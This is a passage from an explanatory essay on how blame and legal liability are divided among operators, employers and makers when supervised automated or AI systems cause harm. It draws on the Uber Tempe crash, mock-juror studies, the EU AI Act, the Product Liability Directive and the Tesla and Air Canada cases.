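| Contributing: Uber assessed risks inadequately, oversaw operators ineffectively and did too little about their growing complacent | Prosecutors brought no charges. Uber settled with the family, and the governor stopped its tests in Arizona |
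| Contributing: Arizona's transport department did not oversee testing sufficiently | The NTSB recommended that the state require a safety plan before testing |
| Contributing: Herzberg, who had drugs in her blood, crossed away from a crosswalk | She died in the crash |

The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so a prosecutor in another county made the decision not to charge the company. Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but did not explain why. Prosecutors charged Vasquez in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, and the case ended almost three years later. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), the prosecutor said at the hearing that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer argued that, with only one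 person in the car, an accident was bound to happen sooner or later.

### Who gets the blame and who deserves it

MIT Technology Review separates who deserves the blame when an algorithm causes harm from who actually gets it. Elish's term covers both. It means that blame tends to fall on the operator and that this is unfair, and each claim needs its own evidence.

The pattern is real, but three accidents can't show how common it is, especially as Elish chose them to illustrate it. She also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. The overdoses happened when a technician typed commands quickly and the machine wrongly showed that it had delivered no dose. Press reports blamed the computer, and lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. The accidents became public only about two years after the first overdose,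 and by then investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects crumple zones mostly after sudden, highly publicised accidents, when reporters need a cause before anyone has had time to find it.

Whether an operator deserves blame depends on the case. It is fair to blame operators who had the information and the means to prevent the harm but did less than a conscientious person in the same job would have done. By that test, the operators at Three Mile Island deserve little blame for shutting off the pumps, because other careful people with the same misleading gauge might well have done the same. The Air France pilots are harder to judge. They failed at a basic flying skill, but the two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated planes, and the official investigation also found fault with their training.

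Vasquez deserves some blame. The road was visible, the brakes worked, and earlier in the trip she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Few people would excuse that in an ordinary driver. The NTSB calls her distraction deliberate, but it also says that prolonged distraction is a typical effect of monitoring an automated system, and that people are "very poor" at such monitoring. Both can be true, because someone can choose to look at a phone and still be much more likely to do so in a car that has driven itself without incident for weeks.

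Uber was in a better position to foresee an operator's lapse. Its test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. If operators had been badly distracted on only one trip in 1,000, there would have been 50 dangerous trips on that route alone. No one could have predicted which trips, but the company could have measured the rate from its own camera recordings. Uber should have planned for these lapses much as it should have planned for expected software errors.

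The unfairness in Tempe is mainly that only Vasquez faced criminal punishment, not that she was punished for something she couldn't help. Visual Expert, a website about human perception in accidents, finds it surprising that NTSB investigators accepted the research on vigilance yet listed Uber's failings only as contributing factors. That ranking makes more sense if "probable cause" means the last failure without which the crash would not have happened. It is less useful as a guide to who should have acted differently, since a second operator or working emergency brakes might also have prevented the crash.

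### Experiments on drivers and machines

People seem to blame operators partly because of how they judge accidents in general, regardless of news coverage. Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people to judge imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian (*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, 2018; published in a journal in 2020). Most of the cars had a main driver and a standby driver who could step in, and either could be a person or a machine.

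In some of the stories, only the standby driver made a mistake. The car was on a safe course, and the standby driver steered it into the pedestrian. Participants blamed the standby driver, with no significant difference between a person and a machine in that role. In other stories, the main driver was about to hit the pedestrian and the standby driver failed to step in, as in Tempe. Both drivers were at fault in these stories, and participants blamed the person more than the machine.

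The table gives average ratings for such crashes from one of the studies. They combine blame with causal responsibility, and those for the machine also cover the company that made it. (The ratings for the person are worked out from the published analysis.)

| Car | Person | Machine and maker |
|---|---|---|
| Machine drives alone | – | 76 |
| Machine drives, person monitors | 70 | 60 |
| Person drives, machine monitors | 73 | 49 |

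The machine's rating fell from 76 to 60 when a person who also failed to save the pedestrian was added, although the machine's mistake was the same in both cases. Some reduction is reasonable when two drivers share a task. But in another of the studies, the driving machine was rated 68 when its standby was a second machine and 57 when its standby was a person. Participants evidently treated a human standby as a better excuse than a machine standby. They rated people and machines as equally competent, so low expectations of machines don't explain the difference.

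The effect disappeared when the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five. The participants read short stories that left out details like those the NTSB discovered about Uber, such as the disabled brakes. People who learn about the company's decisions might well blame it more. Attitudes may also have changed since 2018, now that many more people have used AI.

### Mock jurors and doctors

Experiments about doctors, unlike the car studies, examine what happens when the supervisor disagrees with the AI. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) described a doctor treating a woman for ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a drug or an unusual dose five times as high. The doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed. American adults then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable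 doctor could have made that decision. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and added German participants, including doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, whereas American courts use juries.

| AI's advice and the doctor's response | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
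|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

The second row has the lowest rating in every group, partly because this doctor gave a dose that neither the AI nor normal practice supported. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose shows the effect of the AI more fairly. In 2020, Americans rated a doctor 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended the dose they gave than if it had advised against it, whether the dose was standard or unusual. In 2023, the difference was 0.42 points for both doses. The two surveys recruited people through different companies, so it isn't certain that attitudes changed.

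It is reasonable to give the AI's advice some weight. If a reliable tool's advice matches a doctor's decision, that is evidence that the decision was sensible, and a doctor who overrules the tool should have a reason. But this means a doctor who follows bad advice is safer from blame than one who makes the same bad decision alone.

Radiologists face a similar problem when the AI is right. More than 1,300 people judged cases in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). The researchers concluded that missing something the AI had found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without any AI. Penn State reports that mock jurors were less likely to hold the radiologist liable if the AI had also missed the problem or if they learned how often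 the AI was wrong.

In a follow-up published in 2026, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who overruled a correct AI warning of a brain bleed. The patient then received a blood thinner. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the warning. In the other, the radiologist looked at it both before and after. The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion each time, but AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports very different verdicts:

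| How the radiologist worked | Mock jurors who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| One reading, after the AI's warning | 74.7% |
| Two readings, before and after the warning | 52.9% |
| No AI | 56.3% |

Some leniency for the second radiologist seems fair, since looking twice is more careful than looking once. But a hospital might adopt double reading because it helps win lawsuits, whether or not it helps patients. Cabitza's ECG study gives some reason to doubt that double reading helps patients, so a hospital should also measure its effect on them.

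We can't tell from these experiments whether jurors would blame a doctor more than the maker or the hospital, because participants were asked only about the doctor. The chemotherapy studies also left out the expert witnesses that a real jury would hear.

### How supervisors judge themselves

Blame also depends on whether supervisors think they deserve it, because someone who feels guilty may not defend themselves. Elish warns that people who believe they were at fault may not use their legal rights.

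The drone experiment by Faas and colleagues measured this feeling directly. 274 people monitored a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Each time, an alarm sounded, and ten seconds later the screen showed six possible actions. The participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Some participants could choose from all six actions, while for others a simulated AI had greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the first nine emergencies, the AI left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everybody would experience at least one crash. Participants then rated how far they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

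People with one available action made the best and fastest decisions, as expected when the only working button was the right one. They also felt least responsible for a crash. Accuracy and felt responsibility did not differ significantly among people with two, four or six actions. All groups held the developer about equally responsible. According to the paper's abstract, the same was true of the AI, but the detailed results show a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions, without making clear which group blamed the AI more.

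Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without making supervisors feel less responsible, as long as a meaningful choice remains. The last emergency casts some doubt on this. Nobody could have prevented that crash, yet people with several buttons felt more responsible for it than people with one, perhaps just because they had a choice on the screen.

Another, simpler explanation is that participants with several options had more chances to crash the drone through their own mistakes in the first nine emergencies, and some may have been thinking of those crashes when they answered. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking only about the unavoidable crash, or by comparing only participants who had made no earlier mistakes.

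If the appearance of choice is enough, designers could get operators to take the blame willingly just by giving them a screen with two useless buttons. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer such "pseudo-choices". But the study used a simulation in which nobody could get hurt, and most of the participants probably had little experience with drones. A professional who knew that neither button worked might feel angry instead of guilty.

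### Who gains from a nominal supervisor

A company can benefit from having a user supervise its AI system even if that person prevents no accidents. After a failure, the company can say that the system worked as intended and blame the user, whose job was to catch the system's mistakes. If nobody had that job, the same failure would clearly be the system's fault.

This can make safety improvements look like a bad investment. Suppose a company expects accidents to cost it £10 million a year, and a better braking system would prevent half of them for £4.5 million. The system is worth buying because it would save the company £5 million. Now suppose the company adds a nominal supervisor who prevents no accidents, and its share of the costs falls by a fifth, about as much as the machine's blame fell in the experiment by Awad and colleagues. The braking system would then save the company only £4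 million, so it would no longer pay for itself.

The numbers are invented, and the person the public blames isn't always the one who pays the legal costs. An employee can rarely pay for a serious accident, and courts can make the employer pay instead. Blaming the employee probably does more to protect the company's reputation, and its managers from prosecution, than to protect its money.

Companies were shifting blame to users long before AI. Kroll, Smart and colleagues recall in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) that the American car industry promoted the view that crashes were isolated incidents caused by reckless drivers, until Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) drew attention to the design of the cars. They argue that much current work on AI safety similarly pushes responsibility down to front-line developers and users, even though accidents mostly come from how a whole organisation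 works.

Advertising can praise a machine's abilities even though its operator remains responsible for it. Elish quotes a 1986 newspaper article that praised a new Airbus as clever enough to protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot". Yet American rules made the pilot directly responsible for the aircraft, and still do. In 2015, Elon Musk said Tesla's Autosteer was almost good enough for drivers to take their hands off the wheel, but that they could not yet give up responsibility. That might have been sensible advice about an unfinished product, but it also meant that Tesla could take credit when the car drove well, while the owner was responsible when it drove badly.

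None of this shows that companies appoint supervisors in order to have someone to blame. Elish acknowledges that crumple zones can arise by accident. Uber had technical reasons for its decisions and probably expected its operators to prevent crashes. A company can also choose not to rely on a human supervisor. Google's self-driving car project changed direction after deciding that it couldn't reasonably solve the problem of handing control to a person in an emergency.

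After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car, kept the Volvo's emergency braking on, and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. It also added cameras that alerted the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. These changes suggest what Uber could have done earlier. Replacing Vasquez with a more careful person would have achieved none of this. Uber had the second operator and the Volvo's braking in place when it restarted testing in December 2018, after internal and external reviews but before the NTSB had finished investigating or prosecutors had decided whether to charge the company. So a company can learn from an accident without being convicted, though the threat of prosecution may have helped.

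### The case for naming someone

There are still good reasons to name a supervisor. If a system harms someone, the victim or their family can question that person. Without one, each department in a large organisation may refer them to another. A supervisor who knows they will have to answer for the result also has a reason to pay attention. Elish partly agrees, accepting that it is reasonable to hold people accountable because machines can't be accountable to society in a way that serves justice.

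The first reason works only if the named person knows the answers. Vasquez could tell Herzberg's family why she was looking down, but not why Uber had turned off the emergency brakes or removed the second operator. Longo recommends making people accountable according to their role, because otherwise blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the system. For a test car, this could mean recording who approved each change to the safety equipment, so that a victim's family could question that person as well as the driver.

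The threat of blame encourages care, which helps when a supervisor could do better by trying harder. It might have persuaded Vasquez to put her phone away. It would not have helped the Air France pilots, who already had every reason to be careful because their own lives were at risk, but who lacked practice and a clear understanding of what the plane was doing.

Blame can also make doctors too cautious to overrule an AI. If jurors punish doctors for overruling an AI that turns out to be right, a nervous doctor's safest course is to agree with it, which defeats the purpose of having a doctor check it. Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong seems to reduce the problem, and a hospital could reduce it further by recording the doctor's reasons for disagreeing at the time. A doctor who overruled the AI for a good reason could then show a jury that record, even if the AI turned out to be right.

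## How the law divides liability between user, employer and maker

Whether a written record of reasons protects a doctor depends on how the patient sues. Patients can claim that somebody was careless, that an employer is liable for an employee's carelessness, or that a product was defective. Prosecutors occasionally bring criminal charges as well. Human supervision affects all four kinds of case, sometimes helping the patient and sometimes the maker.

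### Four routes to liability

In a negligence claim, the patient must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, did less than a reasonable person would have done, and caused the harm by doing so. Courts compare a doctor with a competent doctor in the same field. This legal standard resembles the test for blameworthiness, but it mostly ignores personal limits. A doctor who tries hard but lacks ordinary skill is negligent in law, even if nobody would criticise them morally.

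In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand expressed the standard as a formula. Someone is careless if they skip a precaution whose burden *B* is smaller than the probability of harm *P* times the size of the loss *L*:

*B* < *PL*.

Suppose a second reading costs a hospital £8 per wrist and would prevent one missed fracture in every 1,000 wrists, and that a missed fracture does £15,000 of harm. Then *PL* is £15 per wrist, and the hospital should pay for the second reading. (These numbers are invented.)

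Courts rarely do this calculation, but it shows how a supervisor affects the maker's duty. If doctors catch half of the tool's misses, *P* is halved, and some improvements to the tool are no longer worth their cost. That is sensible when doctors do catch half, but if a court assumes this without evidence, it may excuse the maker because of protection that patients don't have.

The second route is an employer's vicarious liability for its staff. This applies only if an employee was negligent, and software can't be negligent. If the fracture tool reported on X-rays by itself, the patient would usually have to prove that the hospital was careless in choosing or monitoring it. Having a doctor check the tool's reports can therefore make it easier for a patient to get compensation from the hospital.

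If the doctor had only twenty seconds per image, the patient may need to claim that the organisation breached its own duties of care. A court might still hold the doctor to the ordinary standard, or it might decide that no competent doctor could have done better and look at who set the schedule. Mayrhofer (2025), in *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions*, approaches an organisation's own duties of care by asking which precautions were possible and which were reasonable. A slower schedule would nearly always be possible, so most of the argument would be about whether it was reasonable.

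Under product liability, the maker in principle pays if a defect in the product caused the harm, and the patient doesn't have to prove carelessness. But American courts often judge a product's design and warnings by tests close to negligence.

American makers of prescription drugs and medical devices also have a defence called the learned intermediary doctrine. They can fulfil their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor, who knows the patient and makes the decision. If the maker of the fracture tool told the hospital's doctors that it misses 10 fractures in 100, it probably wouldn't have to tell the patient.

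The doctrine makes sense if the doctor has time to use the warning. It is much less convincing if the doctor signs 180 reports an hour, though the maker could still point out that it gave the warning. The defence generally concerns warnings and doesn't excuse a defective design. A doctor's mistake doesn't automatically free the maker either, and both can be liable if the mistake was foreseeable.

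Criminal law requires more serious fault than civil law. Under the American Model Penal Code, which many states have drawn on, people are reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. Criminal negligence covers people who should have noticed such a risk but didn't. The charge against the safety driver in Tempe was based on criminal negligence.

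A criminal case is easier to bring when a person was supervising the AI tool. Prosecutors can show a jury a driver looking down for several seconds. To convict a manager of recklessness, they would need evidence that the manager personally knew supervision was failing and carried on anyway. In a large company, that knowledge may be spread over several people, none of whom knew enough to be guilty.

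### What the EU AI Act requires of makers and users

The AI Act is mainly a safety law. Authorities can fine companies that break it, but it doesn't give an injured patient a right to compensation. Botero Arcila argues in *AI liability in Europe* that liability law is needed alongside safety rules, because injured people should receive compensation and safety rules alone may not give everyone enough reason to be careful.

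Article 14 of the Act is about how providers design high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely

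The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. In most uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use these systems must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, report serious incidents, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

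These duties fit Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight fairly well. Being able to override the system gives the supervisor causal power, and understanding its output gives epistemic access. The Act is weakest on self-control, because neither article mentions workload or time per decision, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A lawyer could argue that a doctor with twenty seconds per image lacks the "necessary support", but the hospital could reply that it provided training, a good screen and a colleague to call.

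*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that Article 14 requires a person to be able to override the system but doesn't require anyone to be present. A hospital's tool can therefore fully comply with Article 14 even if its doctors provide no useful supervision.

Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, postponed both because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready:

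| Kind of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, education and border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The fracture tool would normally belong in the second row. The high-risk rules apply to a tool that was on the market before August 2028 only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. So a private clinic could buy a tool in 2027 and use it for years without either article applying to it.

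The dates could matter less for hospitals if the rules change. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify the law on medical devices. It would also amend the AI Act's list of product laws, which determines how the Act applies to those devices.

The July amendment also weakened a more general duty to train staff. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, but now they must take measures to support that understanding, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Article 26 will still require trained overseers for high-risk systems.

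### A duty to know about automation bias

Article 14 of the AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier rule in EU law that names a cognitive bias. The article mentions no other cognitive biases, although overseers probably have them.

Laux and Ruschemeier find two mismatches between the rule and the research. First, the Act requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias but sets no limit on how often overseers may follow wrong advice. Awareness may not help much, since even the trained doctors in the Pakistani trial did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors. A provider could plausibly claim to have met its duty by showing a daily warning about automation bias.

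The other mismatch is that Article 14 places the duty to enable awareness of automation bias on the provider, but the causes of that bias include how the work is organised as well as how the system is designed. The fracture tool's maker can't give doctors more time. The hospital can, but it has only the general duties in Article 26.

Even a stricter rule would be hard to enforce. Proving automation bias in a particular case requires knowing what the doctor would have decided without the tool, and often also what the right decision was. In the case of the broken wrist, the right decision is known, but the doctor might have missed the fracture even without the tool.

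Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards for the Act to refer to current research on the bias. They also ask whether the law should regulate the risk itself. One way would be to test groups of decisions. If a hospital's doctors find 80 of 100 fractures without the tool and only 50 of the same 100 when the tool has marked nothing, the tool has made them worse at finding those fractures. An inspector could act on that drop without knowing what went wrong in any single case.

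### The overseer as a liability sponge

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) cites a warning by Melanie Fink, a law professor at Leiden University, that the human overseer may become a "liability sponge" who absorbs legal responsibility for failures of the whole system.

Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) explains that civil servants can be formally accountable for decisions made with AI while lacking the time or understanding to influence them. Fink says this sets them up for failure. An organisation may also relax its other safeguards because it has a human in the loop.

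An article in JOLT Digest, an online publication of Harvard's law and technology journal, goes further, arguing that overseers get blamed for ignoring the data if they override the AI before a tragedy, and for enforcing its bias if they follow it. It concludes that a regulator that requires a task people can't reliably perform is in effect requiring a breach of duty.

This describes the overseer's predicament well but goes too far as an account of EU law. Articles 14 and 26 impose duties on providers and deployers, so an authority that finds the oversight inadequate can't use them to fine a doctor who was only following the hospital's arrangements. In a negligence case, the doctor can also argue that no competent person could have done better.

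The doctor faces more danger from how the arrangement might be used under other parts of the law. To comply with Article 26, a hospital may well record that a particular doctor is a competent overseer with the necessary authority and support. After an accident, the patient's lawyer, a professional body or a prosecutor could use that record against the doctor. Having complained in writing before the accident that the support didn't exist would help the doctor.

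Fink would keep human oversight. She separates roles that focus on outputs, on the process and on accountability, and recommends giving people tasks they can do well. People are not very good at checking an algorithm's accuracy, but they can listen to those affected by a decision. For example, a hospital could have a nurse phone patients ten days after a wrist X-ray that looked normal and ask whether the wrist still hurts. That might catch some fractures that neither the tool nor a hurried doctor could see, early enough to treat them.

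### The new Product Liability Directive

An EU directive from 1985 already made producers pay for defective products without proof of fault, but it was unclear whether software was a product. The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) clarifies that software, including AI, can count as one, as *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) notes. The directive covers death and injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help someone who lost money on a chatbot's investment tip.

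Being able to sue is of little use to a patient who can't find out how the tool works. The directive deals with this in several ways:

- **Disclosure:** once a patient has made a plausible case, a court can order the maker to hand over relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- **Presumed defect:** the court presumes a defect if the maker doesn't disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned.
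- **Presumed causation:** if the product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- **Complex cases:** where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the harm, is likely.

The maker can rebut each of these presumptions with evidence.

Another rule bears directly on human supervision. If a defect and a third party's mistake together cause the harm, the maker still owes the patient full compensation. A maker can't reduce what it owes the patient by pointing to the doctor, though it may be able to recover some of the money from the doctor's employer afterwards. This takes away much of the legal benefit of having a nominal supervisor. (A mistake by the injured person can still reduce the compensation.)

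EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Older products stay under the old rules, so courts will apply both for years. National laws can also differ in some respects. For example, a country may, within limits, remove the maker's defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. In a country that misses the deadline, a patient generally can't enforce the directive itself against a private company.

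A maker that breaks the AI Act could be more likely to lose a product liability case. Nannini and colleagues consider failure to meet the Act's accuracy requirements strong evidence of a defect. The same reasoning could apply to Article 14 if a screen made it too hard for a doctor to reject the tool's output. But Article 14 won't apply to medical devices until August 2028, so for nearly 20 months patients will be able to sue under the new directive but not use this argument.

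The proposed AI Liability Directive was meant to accompany the directive. It would have made it easier for people suing for negligence to get evidence about high-risk AI and to prove that somebody's fault led to the harmful output. The European Commission withdrew it from its work programme in February 2025, and *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reports that no successor is planned. The EU has therefore made it easier to sue the maker but not the doctor or the hospital, which could encourage patients to blame the tool even when the hospital's schedule was the real problem.

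### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known American verdict on a supervised machine concerns a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV with two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

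McGee was on the loop, like the driver in Tempe, and had obviously stopped supervising. Tesla blamed him and pointed out that he had been pressing the accelerator. In August 2025, the jury nevertheless found Tesla 33% responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. Dividing the sum of these by 0.33 gives the total:

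| | Share of responsibility | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | 67% | about $86 million |
| Tesla | 33% | $42.6 million |
| Both | 100% | about $129 million |

The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing its total to about $243 million. McGee did not owe the plaintiffs the $86 million because he had settled with them before the trial.

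In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) page lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber, a business lobby, objects that the verdict would create a duty to install safety features that aren't standard in the industry. Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If that means three times Tesla's share of the compensation, the punitive damages would fall to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million.

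The verdict shows that a maker can be liable even when the supervisor was inattentive. But the compensation alone would give the maker a weak incentive to add safety features, because the maker would pay for only a third of the harm. The punitive damages more than made up for this by raising Tesla's bill to almost twice the total compensation. If the appeal court removes them, other makers will have much less reason to worry about inattentive drivers.

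In Florida, defendants generally pay only their own share of the compensation, so victims lose the driver's share if the driver has no money. Under the EU directive, the victims of a defective car could claim the whole compensation from the maker, although European courts rarely award punitive damages. On the jury's figures, the maker would owe about $129 million in Europe and $243 million in Florida, but without punitive damages it would owe less in Florida than in Europe.

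### A chatbot and some invented quotations

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) involved no supervisor. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot said Moffatt could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the airline didn't give the reduction after the trip, as another page of its website explained.

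Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal in British Columbia took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that argument a "remarkable submission". It decided that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or about C$812 with interest and fees.

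The Air Canada ruling was on a small claim and doesn't bind other courts, but it shows that a company can be liable for an AI tool's mistake even when nobody supervised the tool. Air Canada was liable because it had chosen to let a chatbot answer its customers, so the tribunal didn't need to find an employee who had approved the answer. If an employee had glanced at each answer before it went out, the airline would still have been liable, but it could also have disciplined that employee.

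Courts put far more responsibility on the user when lawyers file documents with invented citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. He had written a draft, asked ChatGPT to improve it, and filed the result without reading it through. American judges were still fining lawyers for the same mistake in 2026.

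This seems fair, because lawyers have control over this kind of error. Anyone with access to a legal database can check in a minute or two whether a case exists and contains the quoted words, and no deadline forces a lawyer to cite a case they haven't read. A lawyer who checks every citation will catch nearly all the invented ones, whereas a doctor who studies every X-ray will still miss some fractures.

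The *Noland* court also refused to make the lawyer pay the other side's legal fees, partly because the opposing lawyers hadn't told the court about the fabrications, which they apparently hadn't noticed either. People don't always check, even when it's easy, so courts would probably be wise to run their own automatic check as well as fining lawyers.

### The missed fracture in Europe and the United States

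The patient with the crooked hand could sue the doctor, the hospital or the maker, and the best choice depends on why the fracture was missed. The table applies if the tool reached the market after 9 December 2026 and, for Europe, if the country has made the directive part of its national law.

| What happened | Most likely to pay in the EU | Most likely to pay in the US |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor had ample time and overlooked a clear break | The hospital, for the doctor's negligence | The doctor's insurer, and the hospital if it employs the doctor |
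| The doctor had twenty seconds per image | The hospital | The hospital or the doctor |
| An update cropped the image | The maker, without proof of fault | The maker, though the patient may have to prove careless testing |
| The tool missed a break too faint for most doctors | Probably nobody | Probably nobody |

The first row is an ordinary malpractice case. In Europe, national law decides whether the patient sues the doctor or only the hospital, and the AI Act changes little. In the United States, the doctor is often an independent contractor, so the hospital may not be liable for the doctor's negligence. The tool matters mainly as evidence, because a jury may treat the doctor more leniently if the AI also detected nothing.

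The patient should try to obtain the hospital's schedule as evidence that it allowed twenty seconds per image. American courts let parties demand many of each other's documents before trial. The new EU directive improves access to evidence in claims against makers, but in a negligence claim against a European hospital, access depends on national rules. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive might have helped with such a claim.

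The cropped image is the clearest case for product liability. Under the EU directive, the maker stays responsible for defects that come from its own updates, and the doctor's signature doesn't reduce what the maker owes the patient. In the United States, the maker could first argue that software isn't a product, and courts have disagreed on this. The learned intermediary doctrine would be a poor defence because the maker hadn't warned anybody about the cropping.

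Federal law sometimes gives American makers a stronger defence. The Supreme Court decided in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that many state-law claims fail if the device went through the regulator's most demanding review. Image-reading software usually goes through an easier review, in which the maker must show that the software is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. Patients can generally still sue over products reviewed this way.

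Suppose the patient's loss is 300,000 euros or dollars, and a court holds the hospital 70% responsible and the maker 30%. In the EU, the patient could collect all 300,000 from the maker, which would then have to seek 210,000 from the hospital. In an American state with rules like Florida's, the patient could collect only 90,000 from the maker. If the hospital were bankrupt, the patient would lose the other 210,000.

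The case in the last row of the table is probably the most common, because it covers errors that a good tool and a good doctor make together. A product isn't defective merely because it sometimes fails, and a tool that finds 90 of 100 fractures, as promised, may well be as safe as people are entitled to expect. The doctor did what a competent colleague would have done. The patient is therefore left with a crooked hand and has no claim, unless the country compensates medical injuries without fault or the maker should have used a clearly safer design. If hospitals and makers save money by using such tools, it would be reasonable for them to pay a small amount per image into a fund for these patients.

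### Real supervision or its appearance

Before an accident, the law mostly rewards the appearance of supervision. Inspectors can easily check whether a hospital has named an overseer, but checking whether that person catches errors is expensive. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on how well oversight works. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that companies already treat an organisational chart as proof of proper oversight. Verfassungsblog (2025) warns more generally that human involvement under EU technology law may be a formality.

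After an accident, courts look more closely at what people actually did. The jury in *Benavides* did not accept the driver's duty to watch the road as a complete defence to the claims against Tesla. Under the new EU directive, a maker gains little from a supervisor who catches no errors, because the maker still owes the patient full compensation.

However, only a few failures reach court, and some evidence may be gone by the time they do. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, while a patient normally has three years to bring a claim under the Product Liability Directive, starting when they learn of the harm, the defect and who made the product. If the hospital deletes its logs after six months, nobody may be able to show how long the doctor had the image open.

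The law may discourage hospitals from measuring how well doctors supervise AI tools. Suppose a hospital mixes 100 previously missed cases into its doctors' work, and the doctors find only 20. If the hospital changes nothing, the next patient's lawyer can use the result to show that it knew its safeguard didn't work. A hospital that never ran the test can say that it trusted its doctors. That excuse would be weaker if courts treated failing to run a cheap, well-known test as negligence in itself. Regulators could also require the test and set a minimum catch rate for any hospital that counts its doctors as a safeguard.

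## Supervising AI agents that act faster than anyone can watch

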